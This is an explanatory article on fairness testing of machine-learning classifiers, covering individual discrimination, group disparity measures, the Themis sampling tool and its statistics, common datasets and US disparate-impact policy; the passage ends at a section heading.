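# Fairness testing of deep learning models: individual discrimination, group disparity and the search strategies used to find them

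## What does a fairness test of a neural network look for?

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing that looks for unfair behaviour in a program by running it. The programs are mostly classifiers, models that take in a record about a person and return one of a few labels, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan. One label is usually the favourable outcome, which the person would want. Some fields in the record, typically sex, race or age, are protected attributes, which should not affect the decision. A developer trains a classifier on past records with known outcomes, adjusting the model until its labels match those outcomes as often as possible. If past lenders treated women worse than men, the records reflect that treatment, and the model can learn it without anyone intending it to.

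Testers look for two kinds of unfairness. Individual discrimination occurs when a model decides differently for two inputs that differ only in protected attributes. Group disparity is a difference between groups in how often they get the favourable outcome or how often the model is wrong about them. Software engineers took up fairness as a testing problem with *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), which presented a tool that generates its own test inputs. A survey also titled *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) collected 100 papers on the subject, 89% of them from 2019 or later.

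A reviewer reading the code of a conventional loan program might find a line that deducts points from applicants under 25. A neural network's code has no such line, because it only describes layers of units, called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a simple function. The network's decisions depend on the weights, which are set by training. One network used in the experiments in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) has hidden layers of 256, 256, 128, 64 and 32 neurons, which comes to about 111,000 weights with 11 input features. The sex field feeds directly into 256 of those weights and is mixed with every other feature from then on. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes discrimination in such models as more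 "hidden" than in traditional decision software, because nobody yet knows how to interpret them fully. Testers therefore experiment on the network instead of relying on its code.

### Individual discrimination

The broad principle is that a system should treat similar people similarly. Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, write it as $|f(a) - f(a')| \le \tau$, where $a$ and $a'$ are similar individuals, $f$ is the model and $\tau$ is a tolerance. This is difficult to apply because someone has to define a measure of similarity for each task. Most testers avoid the problem by treating two people as similar only if they match on every feature that is not protected.

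Zhang and colleagues give the formal version. The input domain is every combination of feature values that the model accepts, whether or not such a person exists. An input $x$ from that domain is a discriminatory instance of the model $D$ if the domain also contains an $x'$ for which three things hold:

- $x$ and $x'$ differ in at least one protected attribute;
- $x$ and $x'$ have the same value for every unprotected feature;
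- $D(x) \neq D(x')$.

The inputs $x$ and $x'$ form a discriminatory pair. Checking one input means running the network on copies of it with different protected attribute values. If the protected attributes are sex, with two values, and race, with five, there are ten combinations, so each input has nine such copies.

One worked case is a census record coded as 13 numbers. The ninth number is sex, with 1 for male and 0 for female, and the twelfth is weekly working hours, here 40. Changing the ninth number to 0 did not change the network's income prediction, so the record was not a discriminatory instance. A similar record, with 41 hours and a few other fields altered, was discriminatory, which shows that an input that fails the test can be close to one that passes.

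The definition covers only how the model responds to a changed field, not how the decision would have gone had the person belonged to another group. Chen and colleagues call the testers' definition "causal fairness" and use "counterfactual fairness" for a more demanding one, in which the tester also changes any other features that the protected attribute influences. The simple flip can be done without knowing what those influences are, which largely explains its popularity.

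A toy network illustrates the definition. Its inputs are an income band $x$ from 0 to 5 and a protected attribute $a$ that is 0 or 1. Its one hidden neuron computes $h = \max(0,\ x + 2a - 3)$, and the lender approves the loan when $h$ is at least 1. The 12 possible inputs fit in one table, with each pair of twins side by side.

| Income band $x$ | $h$ when $a = 0$ | Decision | $h$ when $a = 1$ | Decision | Discriminatory pair? |
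|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | refuse | 0 | refuse | no |
| 1 | 0 | refuse | 0 | refuse | no |
| 2 | 0 | refuse | 1 | approve | yes |
| 3 | 0 | refuse | 2 | approve | yes |
| 4 | 1 | approve | 3 | approve | no |
| 5 | 2 | approve | 4 | approve | no |

Belonging to group 1 has the same effect on the network's decision as having an income two bands higher. It changes the decision only for applicants in bands 2 and 3, whom the network refuses if $a$ is 0 and approves if $a$ is 1.

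Galhotra and colleagues defined two scores that can be computed from such a table. The causal discrimination score is the fraction of inputs that are discriminatory instances, which here is 4 of 12, or 1/3. The group discrimination score is the highest favourable-outcome rate of any group minus the lowest. The network approves 4 of the 6 inputs with $a = 1$ and 2 of the 6 with $a = 0$, so this score is also 1/3, though the two scores can differ. Both scores weight every combination of values equally, so they can include discrimination that no real applicant would face, as would happen here if all of a lender's applicants were in bands 4 and 5.

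### Group disparity

Most work on group disparity uses one or more of three measures. In the definitions, $\hat{Y} = 1$ means a favourable decision, $Y = 1$ means the person turns out to merit it (by repaying the loan, for example), and $A$ is the person's group.

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

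Equal opportunity requires this only among people who merit the favourable decision. In other words, the groups must have equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who do not merit it, so that false positive rates must match as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

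The last two come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). A hypothetical lender with 100 applicants in each group shows how the three can give different results.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 | |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 0 points |
| Approved, out of those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 10 points |
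| Approved overall | 56% | 38% | 18 points |

This lender satisfies equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, because a defaulter in group 0 is twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group 1. It also fails statistical parity by 18 points.

Whether that last failure is unfair is debatable. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 60 and the 40 who repay, and would miss statistical parity by 20 points, more than the imperfect lender does. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to statistical parity, and add that a lender could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the approval rates match. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. This is an advantage only if the recorded outcomes are sound, and Chen and colleagues list biased labels among the known faults of training data. If past officials judged one group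 more harshly, a model that reproduces their verdicts exactly will still score perfectly on equalized odds.

The best-known dispute about group disparity concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A 2016 investigation, quoted by Galhotra and colleagues, found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. If "low risk" is the favourable outcome, this disparity violates equal opportunity.

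### Deciding that a result is wrong

Every software test needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a result is wrong. Such a rule is easy to state for a sorting program but seems impossible to state for a loan model, because nobody knows the correct decision about an applicant whom the tester has made up.

A test for individual discrimination doesn't need to know the correct decision. If the model approves one of two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute and refuses the other, the pair violates the definition whatever the correct decision was. Galhotra and colleagues write that the equivalence of the two outputs "is itself the oracle", and a machine can apply it to millions of generated inputs without human review. Testers had already used this approach elsewhere, for example to check a sine function without knowing any correct values, since $\sin(x)$ must equal $\sin(\pi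 - x)$. Some judgement is still needed when the model returns a number, such as an insurance premium, because someone must decide how large a difference between the two outputs is too large.

The tester also has to choose which attributes to protect, and no test oracle can determine that choice. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a program for recognising cats should discriminate between cats and dogs. A search that detects no discrimination does not generally guarantee a fair model, as *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) notes of its own tool.

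A single pair of inputs cannot show group disparity. The tester needs a set of inputs from each group, a measure and a threshold, and Chen and colleagues describe the threshold as hard to set. Requiring a gap of exactly zero would be too strict, and the choice of a looser threshold can determine whether a model passes. The invented lender above, with rates of 38% and 56%, would pass a rule that tolerates gaps of up to 20 percentage points. It would fail the "80% rule" from the legal literature, which compares the rates as a ratio, because 38% divided by 56% is 0.68. Some researchers replace the fixed threshold with a statistical test of whether the gap could be due to chance. This accounts for sampling noise but does not establish how large a real gap is acceptable.

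Equal opportunity and equalized odds also require a true outcome for every input, which is available for past applicants but not for generated ones. Chen and colleagues found that 46% of their 100 papers study individual fairness and 46% study group fairness, yet nearly all the techniques that generate new test inputs aim at individual discrimination. The need for true outcomes helps to explain this imbalance. Group testers can also often work from real records, whereas two real people who differ only in sex are hard to find, so testers have to construct such pairs.

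### What the tester can see

In black-box testing, the tester sends inputs to the model and sees only the outputs. In white-box testing, the tester also has the weights, the activations (the value each neuron produces for a given input) and the gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. To find the source of the problem in the toy network, a black-box tester would have to run the 12 inputs, while a white-box tester could see it immediately in the weight of 2 on $a$.

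Papers differ on what separates white-box from black-box testing. Chen and colleagues count a method as white-box if it uses the training data, even if it does not use the model's internals. *Latent Imitator* (2023) assumes a black-box tester who has data samples and the list of features and protected attributes, and lacks only inside information such as gradients. Claims that a tool "needs only black-box access" can therefore rest on different assumptions. The distinction matters because companies and public bodies often cannot or will not disclose how their systems work.

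### The two usual datasets

Researchers evaluate most tools on the same few tabular datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of Adult Census Income, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS, and *FairRF* (2026) still uses all three.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), also called Census Income, holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Each has 14 features, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, race and sex, and the task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) holds records of 1,000 borrowers, each with 20 features and a label of good or bad credit risk.

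German Credit has no separate field for sex, only one that combines sex with marital status. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, the common version has severe coding errors, and single men share a code with women who are not single. Nobody can recover a borrower's sex from that field, so a tester who flips "sex" in this dataset is changing something else. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) rates experiments that claim to extract such a variable as "noisy at best". Age is a separate field and does not have this problem. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* traces the popularity of the usual datasets to their use in a few early and influential works, which gave later researchers a reason to use them too. It advises scepticism towards any broad real-world claim that rests on these datasets.

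### Why nobody tabulates a real domain

Six rows were enough to list every possible input to the toy network. Du and Chen report how many distinct inputs each of their eight datasets allows. Four of these counts appear below, with the time it would take to test every input at an assumed one million predictions per second.

| Dataset | Features used | Real records | Possible inputs | Time to run them all |
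|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 12 | 20,708 | 9.2 million | 9 seconds |
| Adult | 11 | 45,222 | 4.81 billion | 80 minutes |
| German Credit | 20 | 1,000 | 8.85 billion | 2.5 hours |
| KDD (a larger census dataset) | 19 | 284,556 | 4.13 × 10¹⁵ | 131 years |

A computer could quickly test every possible input in a domain as small as Law School, so Galhotra and colleagues' claim that exhaustive testing is infeasible for any nontrivial software looks too strong there. But each added feature multiplies the number of inputs. Du and Chen use 11 of Adult's 14 features, and one more feature with 100 possible values would lengthen the test from 80 minutes to five and a half days, and the developer would have to repeat it after each retraining of the model. Testing only the real records would miss most of the domain, since German Credit, for example, has one record for every 8.85 million possible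 inputs. Testers therefore search, using random sampling, probabilistic methods, gradients or symbolic reasoning to decide which inputs to try.

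## Can a model treat individuals alike and still disadvantage a group, or the reverse?

Both can happen, as very small examples show. Suppose a lender's applicants have only four profiles, each a combination of all the unprotected features. Each profile is equally common in groups A and B.

| Profile | Decision in group A | Decision in group B | Discriminatory pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | refuse | yes |
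| 2 | refuse | approve | yes |
| 3 | approve | approve | no |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | no |

The lender approves half of each group, so the group discrimination score is 0. The causal discrimination score is 1/2, because anyone with profile 1 or 2 would get the opposite decision in the other group. The lender favours A on profile 1 and B on profile 2, and these differences cancel out in the group averages.

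A lender could deliberately give two groups equal approval rates while treating otherwise identical individuals differently. Galhotra and colleagues imagine software that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but if savings have the same distribution in both groups, a purple applicant and an otherwise identical green applicant get different decisions 42% of the time. In half of those cases, the green applicant has enough savings and the purple applicant isn't selected (0.3 × 0.7). In the other half, the purple applicant is selected and the green applicant has too little saved (0.3 × 0.7).

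A model can treat individuals alike and still disadvantage a group. For example, a lender might ignore group membership and approve everyone with a high income and no one else. Changing only an applicant's group would never change the decision, so there is no individual discrimination. But if 80% of group A and 30% of group B have high incomes, the approval rates differ by 50 points, because income acts as a proxy for group. Galhotra and colleagues give a real case from 2016. Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not explicitly consider race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood had the service.

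### When the causal score limits the group score

Galhotra and colleagues nevertheless prove that the group discrimination score can never exceed the causal discrimination score for the same attributes. The income lender, with a gap of 50 points and no discriminatory instances, is consistent with this result because both scores weight every possible input equally. With two income levels, high earners make up half of the possible inputs in each group, so the lender approves 50% of both groups and both scores are 0.

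The proof is short. Let $z$ be a profile, let $n$ be the number of profiles, and let $S(a,z)$ be 1 if the model approves a member of group $a$ with profile $z$ and 0 if it refuses. The approval rate of group $a$ is $p_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_z S(a,z)$. Take $a$ to be the group with the highest rate and $b$ the group with the lowest. The group score is then

$$p_a - p_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_z \big[S(a,z) - S(b,z)\big] \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_z \big|S(a,z) - S(b,z)\big|$$

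The expression on the right is the fraction of profiles on which groups $a$ and $b$ get different decisions. Every input with such a profile is a discriminatory instance, whatever its group, because either $a$ or $b$ gets the opposite decision. This fraction, and therefore the group score, is at most the causal score.

With only two groups, if the model favours one group on a fraction $u$ of the profiles and the other on a fraction $v$, the group score is $|u - v|$ and the causal score is $u + v$. The scores are equal when the model only ever favours one of the groups, as in the toy network of the previous section, where both were 1/3. Du and Chen note that individual and group measures can correlate in practice, as one would expect when favouritism towards one group is rarely offset by favouritism towards the other.

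The proof needs each profile to have the same weight in every group. Uniform sampling from the whole input domain ensures this, but real populations rarely have it. If $w_a(z)$ is the share of group $a$ with profile $z$, the gap in a real population splits into two sums:

$$p_a - p_b = \underbrace{\sum_z w_a(z)\big[S(a,z) - S(b,z)\big]}_{\text{treatment}} + \underbrace{\sum_z \big[w_a(z) - w_b(z)\big]S(b,z)}_{\text{composition}}$$

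The treatment sum comes from different decisions about people with the same profile, and the composition sum comes from differences in how common each profile is in each group. For the income lender, treatment contributes 0 points and composition contributes all 50. The sums can also have opposite signs and cancel out, so a lender that treats the richer group more harshly may show no gap.

Galhotra and colleagues call either score apparent discrimination when the tester computes it on a chosen part of the domain, such as inputs typical of a bank's customers. Restricting the inputs can hide discrimination elsewhere in the domain. It can also reveal a group disparity like the income lender's, which uniform sampling would miss. Their tool attaches no confidence level to these scores because their accuracy depends on how well the tester describes the population. Their experiments did not measure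 apparent discrimination.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports a similar measurement, made by changing the protected attribute in each test record. With ordinary training, the decision stayed the same for 80.42% of records on average across the datasets, so roughly one record in five was a discriminatory instance. Read literally, Galhotra and colleagues' definition would also require the altered copy to belong to the chosen population, which would exclude most real records because they have no such copy there.

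### What 20 trained models scored

Galhotra and colleagues measured both scores on 20 models trained on Adult or German Credit. Twelve came from four algorithms designed to avoid discrimination by race or by gender (the paper's word for the sex field), and eight from four standard algorithms. They estimated the scores from random samples of the whole domain. The table gives five results, all for models trained on Adult.

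| Model | Trained to be fair by | Tested for | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | gender | gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| The same decision tree | gender | race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes | race | gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Constrained logistic regression | race | gender | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | nothing | race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The decision tree's algorithm takes the protected attribute into account when choosing how to split the data, to reduce group disparity. This worked for gender, but changing only the gender field would still reverse the decision on 11.27% of inputs. Since Adult records two sexes, the relation between $u$ and $v$ implies that the tree favoured one sex on about 5.9% of profiles and the other on about 5.4%. These opposing effects largely cancel, as in the four-profile example.

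The tree's causal score was 38.40% for race, which the algorithm was not set to balance. The group score was nearly as high, so there was hardly any cancellation between the races with the highest and lowest approval rates.

Two rows of the table contradict the theorem. The constrained logistic regression has a group score of 8.90% and a causal score of 7.20%, which is impossible if both are exact. Sampling error is the likely reason. The two estimates use different random inputs, and for a related experiment on the same models the paper allows an error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence. Estimates of the group score also tend to be too high, because the score uses the highest and lowest of several noisy rates. The paper reports two measurements of the tree's causal score for race, 38.40% and 36.6%, so a difference of a point or two between scores means little. The tree's gap of almost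 11 points for gender is much harder to explain by chance, and a second measurement of its causal score gave 11.2%.

None of the eight standard models had a causal score above 2.80% for race or gender alone, and Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the fairness-aware algorithms did better. The comparison is a little unfair to those algorithms, because they were designed to reduce group gaps in real data. When a gap comes from differences in the groups' composition, a model can close it by treating people with the same profile differently. A high causal score for the attribute being balanced may therefore be a consequence of meeting that aim. This would not justify the tree's score for race, which was not the attribute being balanced.

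The paper also reports that the tree's causal score rises from 11.2% for gender to 77.2% for gender, marital status and race together. It suggests that the tree achieves overall fairness by discriminating severely against certain groups. The increase doesn't establish this, because adding attributes can never lower a causal score. Every pair that counted before still counts, and marital status alone scored 36.1%. Finding out whether a particular subgroup fares badly requires a search that compares subgroups.

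### Other definitions of treating individuals alike

The simplest alternative to testing whether a model treats individuals alike by changing the protected attribute is to leave the attribute out of the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. The two approaches are almost equivalent, because a model with a causal score of 0 bases its decisions on the profile alone, just like a model that never received the attribute. A developer can therefore get a perfect causal score by deleting the attribute's column, and the income lender example shows how much disparity between groups can remain.

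Removing group membership from the data can also lead to worse decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's most talented go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and recruits from economics courses could miss the minority's most talented candidates, even if it hired from both groups at the same rate.

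Dwork and colleagues propose instead that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities that a randomised model assigns to each outcome for person $x$, $D$ is the distance between two such sets, and $d$ is how different the two people are for the task. The testers' definition is the special case where $d$ is 0 for pairs who differ only in protected attributes and 1 for all other pairs. Since $D$ is at most 1, setting $d$ to 1 places no restriction on those other pairs.

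They also showed that when $d$ is a proper distance that never exceeds 1, the largest group gap this condition permits equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that members of one group would have to move to match the other group's mix of profiles. In the income example, half of group A would have to move from high to low income. If $d$ between a high and a low earner is 1, the limit is 50 points, which the income lender reaches. If $d$ is only 0.2, the limit is 10 points, and the lender breaks the condition because it gives opposite decisions to people who count as fairly similar.

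The protection then depends on $d$, which Dwork and colleagues suggest a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. The testers' version doesn't require anyone to choose $d$, but it loses most of the protection.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the definition of that name, which also changes any features that the protected attribute influences. Its example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. In a simple numerical version, $U$ is aggressiveness, $A$ is race (0 or 1), $X = A + U$ is the preference for red cars, and the accident risk is $U$. The insurer sees only $A$ and $X$.

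Fitting the risk to both features gives the rule $X - A$, which recovers $U$ exactly. If $A$ and $U$ have equal variance, fitting the risk to $X$ alone gives $X/2$, ignoring constants. The table applies both rules to a driver with $A = 0$ and $U = 2$.

| Rule | Predicted risk as recorded ($A=0$, $X=2$) | Only race changed ($A=1$, $X=2$) | Had the driver been of the other race ($A=1$, $X=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
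| $X - A$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $X/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The testers' definition rejects $X - A$ and accepts $X/2$, and counterfactual fairness does the opposite. Counterfactual fairness gives the better result here, because under $X/2$ one race pays more for the same risk. To avoid this, the insurer has to use race to correct for its effect on the choice of car.

Kusner and colleagues also tested their definition on data about 21,790 US law students, using models that predicted first-year grades. A model without race or sex still gave different predictions when they simulated the students as another race, because entrance exam scores and earlier grades reflected race. Their two counterfactually fair models had typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the model without race or sex. For the simulation, they assumed that their own causal model of the students was correct.

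That assumption is the weak point of the approach. Infinitely many sets of causal equations can fit the same data, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable generally cannot distinguish them. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives the example of a model that scores each person by how far they stand above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. With normally distributed features, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so statistical parity holds. Whether the model is counterfactually fair depends on how a person's feature value in one group correlates with the value the same person would have had in the other. Nobody can measure this correlation, because each person is observed in only one group.

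Galhotra and colleagues object that counterfactual fairness compares distributions and so can miss a model that favours some purple applicants and penalises other, similar ones. This objection has limited force because Kusner and colleagues compare outcomes for a given set of recorded features, so favourable and unfavourable treatment could cancel out only among people with identical records. Kusner and colleagues also reject comparisons of population averages, for much the same reason as Galhotra and colleagues.

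Du and Chen try a compromise that needs less causal knowledge. They estimate which unprotected feature the protected attribute influences most, and let both differ within a pair. In the Adult dataset, for example, age interacts strongly with marital status. But a model that ignored age and used only marital status could fail this test, so a failure no longer proves that the protected attribute itself changed the decision.

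### Which kind to aim for

The case for individual fairness starts from consistency. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model so that it selects men and women at equal rates. A man who is turned down points to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. Hardt and colleagues object that equal rates permit careless choices in one group. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version of this, in which an employer selects unqualified members of a minority to build a case against hiring from that minority in future. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives one practical reason to prefer individual fairness, which is that it allows analysis of single decisions, whereas a gap in rates does not show a developer which decision to examine.

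To reach parity by approving 30% of both groups, the income lender could approve all of group B's high earners but would have to refuse 62.5% of group A's. To reach it by approving 80% of both, it would have to approve about 71% of B's low earners and none of A's. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports that the conflict between group and individual fairness tends to be worse when the groups' averages differ than when only their spreads differ. A lender could satisfy both kinds of fairness by refusing everyone, but *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) rightly dismisses such solutions as useless.

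The case for group fairness rests on biased labels. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, one of which the police arrest more often for the same crime. A model trained on arrests can rate that group as more dangerous without ever using group membership. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that the right target depends on what one assumes about the data. If the data describe people accurately, only methods based on individual fairness are fair. If structural bias has distorted the data, those methods reproduce the distortion, and only group methods avoid discrimination. Which assumption is correct cannot be determined from the data, because the true quantity usually can't be measured.

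Binns replies that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. Suppose a college concludes that disadvantage lowers one group's entrance test scores by 100 points. It can set a group target, or it can build the 100 points into its measure of similarity, so that a score of 1500 from that group counts as equal to 1600 from the other. Either way, the college has to decide which injustice it is correcting and how large it is. This argument is persuasive for Dwork and colleagues' definition, where $d$ can include such an adjustment, but it does not help with the testers' definition, which has no adjustable $d$. A test that changes only the group would report the college's correction as discrimination for every applicant whom the 100 points lifts over the threshold.

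US credit law faces a similar dispute. A rule that never mentions race can still have "disparate impact" if it harms one race more than another, which is close to what group measures detect. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). This liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations challenged the rule in court on 29 October.

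The Federal Trade Commission has also dropped disparate-impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The income lender would have to consider race to narrow the gap if income were the only other information it could use. But it might find a criterion that predicts repayment as well as income does and differs less between the groups, which could narrow the gap without considering anyone's race. The causal score would be 0 before and after the change, so only a group measure could show whether the gap had narrowed.

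## How much can random sampling reveal?

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, draws test inputs at random and estimates both discrimination scores from them. The user supplies the model, a list of its features and their allowed values, the protected attributes to test, a confidence level and a margin of error. To estimate the causal discrimination score, Themis repeats four steps:

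1. It picks a value for every feature, with each allowed value equally likely, and runs the model on the resulting input.
2. It runs the model on copies of the input with other protected values, until one copy gets a different decision or no copies remain.
3. It counts the input as a discriminatory instance if a decision differed, and updates $p$, the share of inputs so far that were discriminatory.
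4. Once the number of inputs $r$ has passed a preset minimum, it stops if the estimated error $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/r}$ is below the margin. Otherwise it draws another input, up to a preset maximum.

Here $z$ depends on the confidence level: 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%.

*Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates a later version of the tool on an invented loan program small enough for its rules to fit in a table.

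| Income | Green or orange applicants | Applicants of other races |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | refuse | approve |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | approve | refuse |
| Over $100,000 | approve | approve |

Race changes the decision in two of the three income brackets. If the brackets are equally likely, the exact causal score for race is 66.7%, close to the 66.9% that Themis reported. The group score would be 0, because every race gets loans in two of the three brackets.

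For the group score, Themis fixes the protected attributes at one combination of values, such as women over 60, and draws the other features at random. It records how often the model gives the favourable decision and stops sampling by the same rule. It repeats this for every combination, then subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. The margin applies to each rate separately, so with two groups, a margin of 5 points on each rate means a margin of about 7 points on the difference.

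Themis also stores every result, so it never runs the model twice on the same input. On the toy network from the first section, whose causal score is 1/3, the stopping rule would require about 590 draws at 99% confidence and a 5-point margin. Because there are only 12 possible inputs, Themis would run the network at most 12 times. In a domain of billions, random draws rarely repeat, so stored results help mainly when Themis reuses the same inputs for several measurements, such as the scores for sex alone and for sex and race together.

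### How many inputs a test needs

Rearranging the error formula gives the number of inputs needed for a margin $\epsilon$:

$$r = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The required sample size is largest when $p$ is 0.5. At 99% confidence and a margin of error of 0.05, it is then $2.576^2 \times 0.25 / 0.0025$, or about 664. The formula does not depend on the size of the input domain, so 664 inputs are enough for both Law School and KDD, even though KDD's domain is hundreds of millions of times larger. Sampling can therefore estimate a score that nobody could compute by running every input.

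However, a margin of 5 percentage points is too coarse for a model that rarely discriminates. Estimating a score of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 2,630 inputs at the same confidence.

Themis can generate as many members of each group as it needs, but an auditor sampling real applicants has to keep drawing until enough members of each group appear. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, finding 664 of its members takes about 13,300 draws. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly measures the sample needed to estimate statistical parity by the minimum number from each group, not by the total.

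Finding one discriminatory instance is a different problem from estimating how common such instances are. If a fraction $q$ of inputs is discriminatory, the chance that $n$ random draws miss all of them is $(1-q)^n$.

| Share of inputs that are discriminatory | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 100 draws find none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 299 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |
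| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99% |

Each tenfold drop in the share of discriminatory inputs multiplies the number of draws needed by about ten. Thirty thousand draws take little compute on a small network that the tester can run locally, but they are expensive on a service that charges for each query.

### Stopping too early

The stopping rule fails when the first inputs contain no discriminatory instance. In that case the score $p$ is 0, so its estimated error is also 0, and Themis stops as soon as it reaches the minimum sample. With a minimum of 100 inputs and a true score of 1%, 37% of tests would stop this way and report a score of 0. The rule also fails when every input so far has been discriminatory, because the estimated error is again 0.

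A run without finds does still limit how high the score can be. The largest $q$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of $n$ clean draws solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 random draws find no discrimination, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the score is below about 3%. Claiming that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 such draws, and random draws can't support a claim of exactly 0 unless they cover the whole domain. *STADS* (2018) approaches the same problem in searches for software security holes, using methods ecologists developed to estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught.

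Even when a test does find something, its real confidence is lower than the stated one. The error formula assumes that the tester fixed the number of draws in advance, but Themis recalculates the error after every draw and stops as soon as it is small enough. This makes it more likely to stop when $p$ happens to be unusually close to 0 or 1. Statisticians correct for this with wider bounds that hold at every sample size at once. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) constructs such bounds for a different task, choosing the best of several options, so that its procedure can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. A fairness tester could do the same, but would need more draws.

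### Searching through sets of attributes

Themis can also search for every set of features whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. This is much more work than measuring one score, because the 13 features that Galhotra and colleagues used from Adult form 8,191 different sets.

Themis tests single attributes first, then pairs, then larger sets, and skips any set that contains one already over the threshold. This shortcut, called pruning, is safe for causal scores because adding attributes can never lower them. It is also safe for group scores because splitting groups cannot lower the highest rate or raise the lowest. For example, if the model approves 60% of women and the tester splits women by age, at least one age group must have a rate of 60% or more, and at least one must have 60% or less. If a group score is over the threshold, the causal score for the same attributes is too, because it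 is at least as high.

If one feature exceeds the threshold, Themis can skip 4,095 of Adult's feature sets, and if one pair does, it can skip 2,047. A model that discriminates heavily crosses the threshold with small sets, so Themis needs fewer tests to check it. Galhotra and colleagues prove that if one model scores at least as high as another on every set, Themis can skip at least the same sets when testing the higher-scoring model.

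With a threshold of 75%, 99% confidence and a 5-point margin, pruning reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for group scores and 148 for causal scores. The geometric means, which give less weight to extreme values, were only 151 and 26.4. For group scores, pruning reduced one model's tests from 6,123,000 to 461, but another's only from 7,730,120 to 6,600,462, a factor of 1.2. Five of the 16 models in the comparison account for about 95% of the sum of the reduction factors used to calculate the 2,849 average, so the geometric mean better indicates what a developer should expect.

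Some of the smallest counts are suspicious. Lowering the threshold from 70% to 60% reduced one search from 3,413 tests to 10. If the other settings stayed the same, ten tests could satisfy the stopping rule only if $p$ was exactly 0 or 1 each time, and the error formula fails at those values. Pruning also relies on estimated scores, so a set that crosses the threshold by chance removes all the larger sets that contain it. The savings don't help a developer who only wants the score for race, or whose model hardly discriminates.

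### Random sampling against directed search

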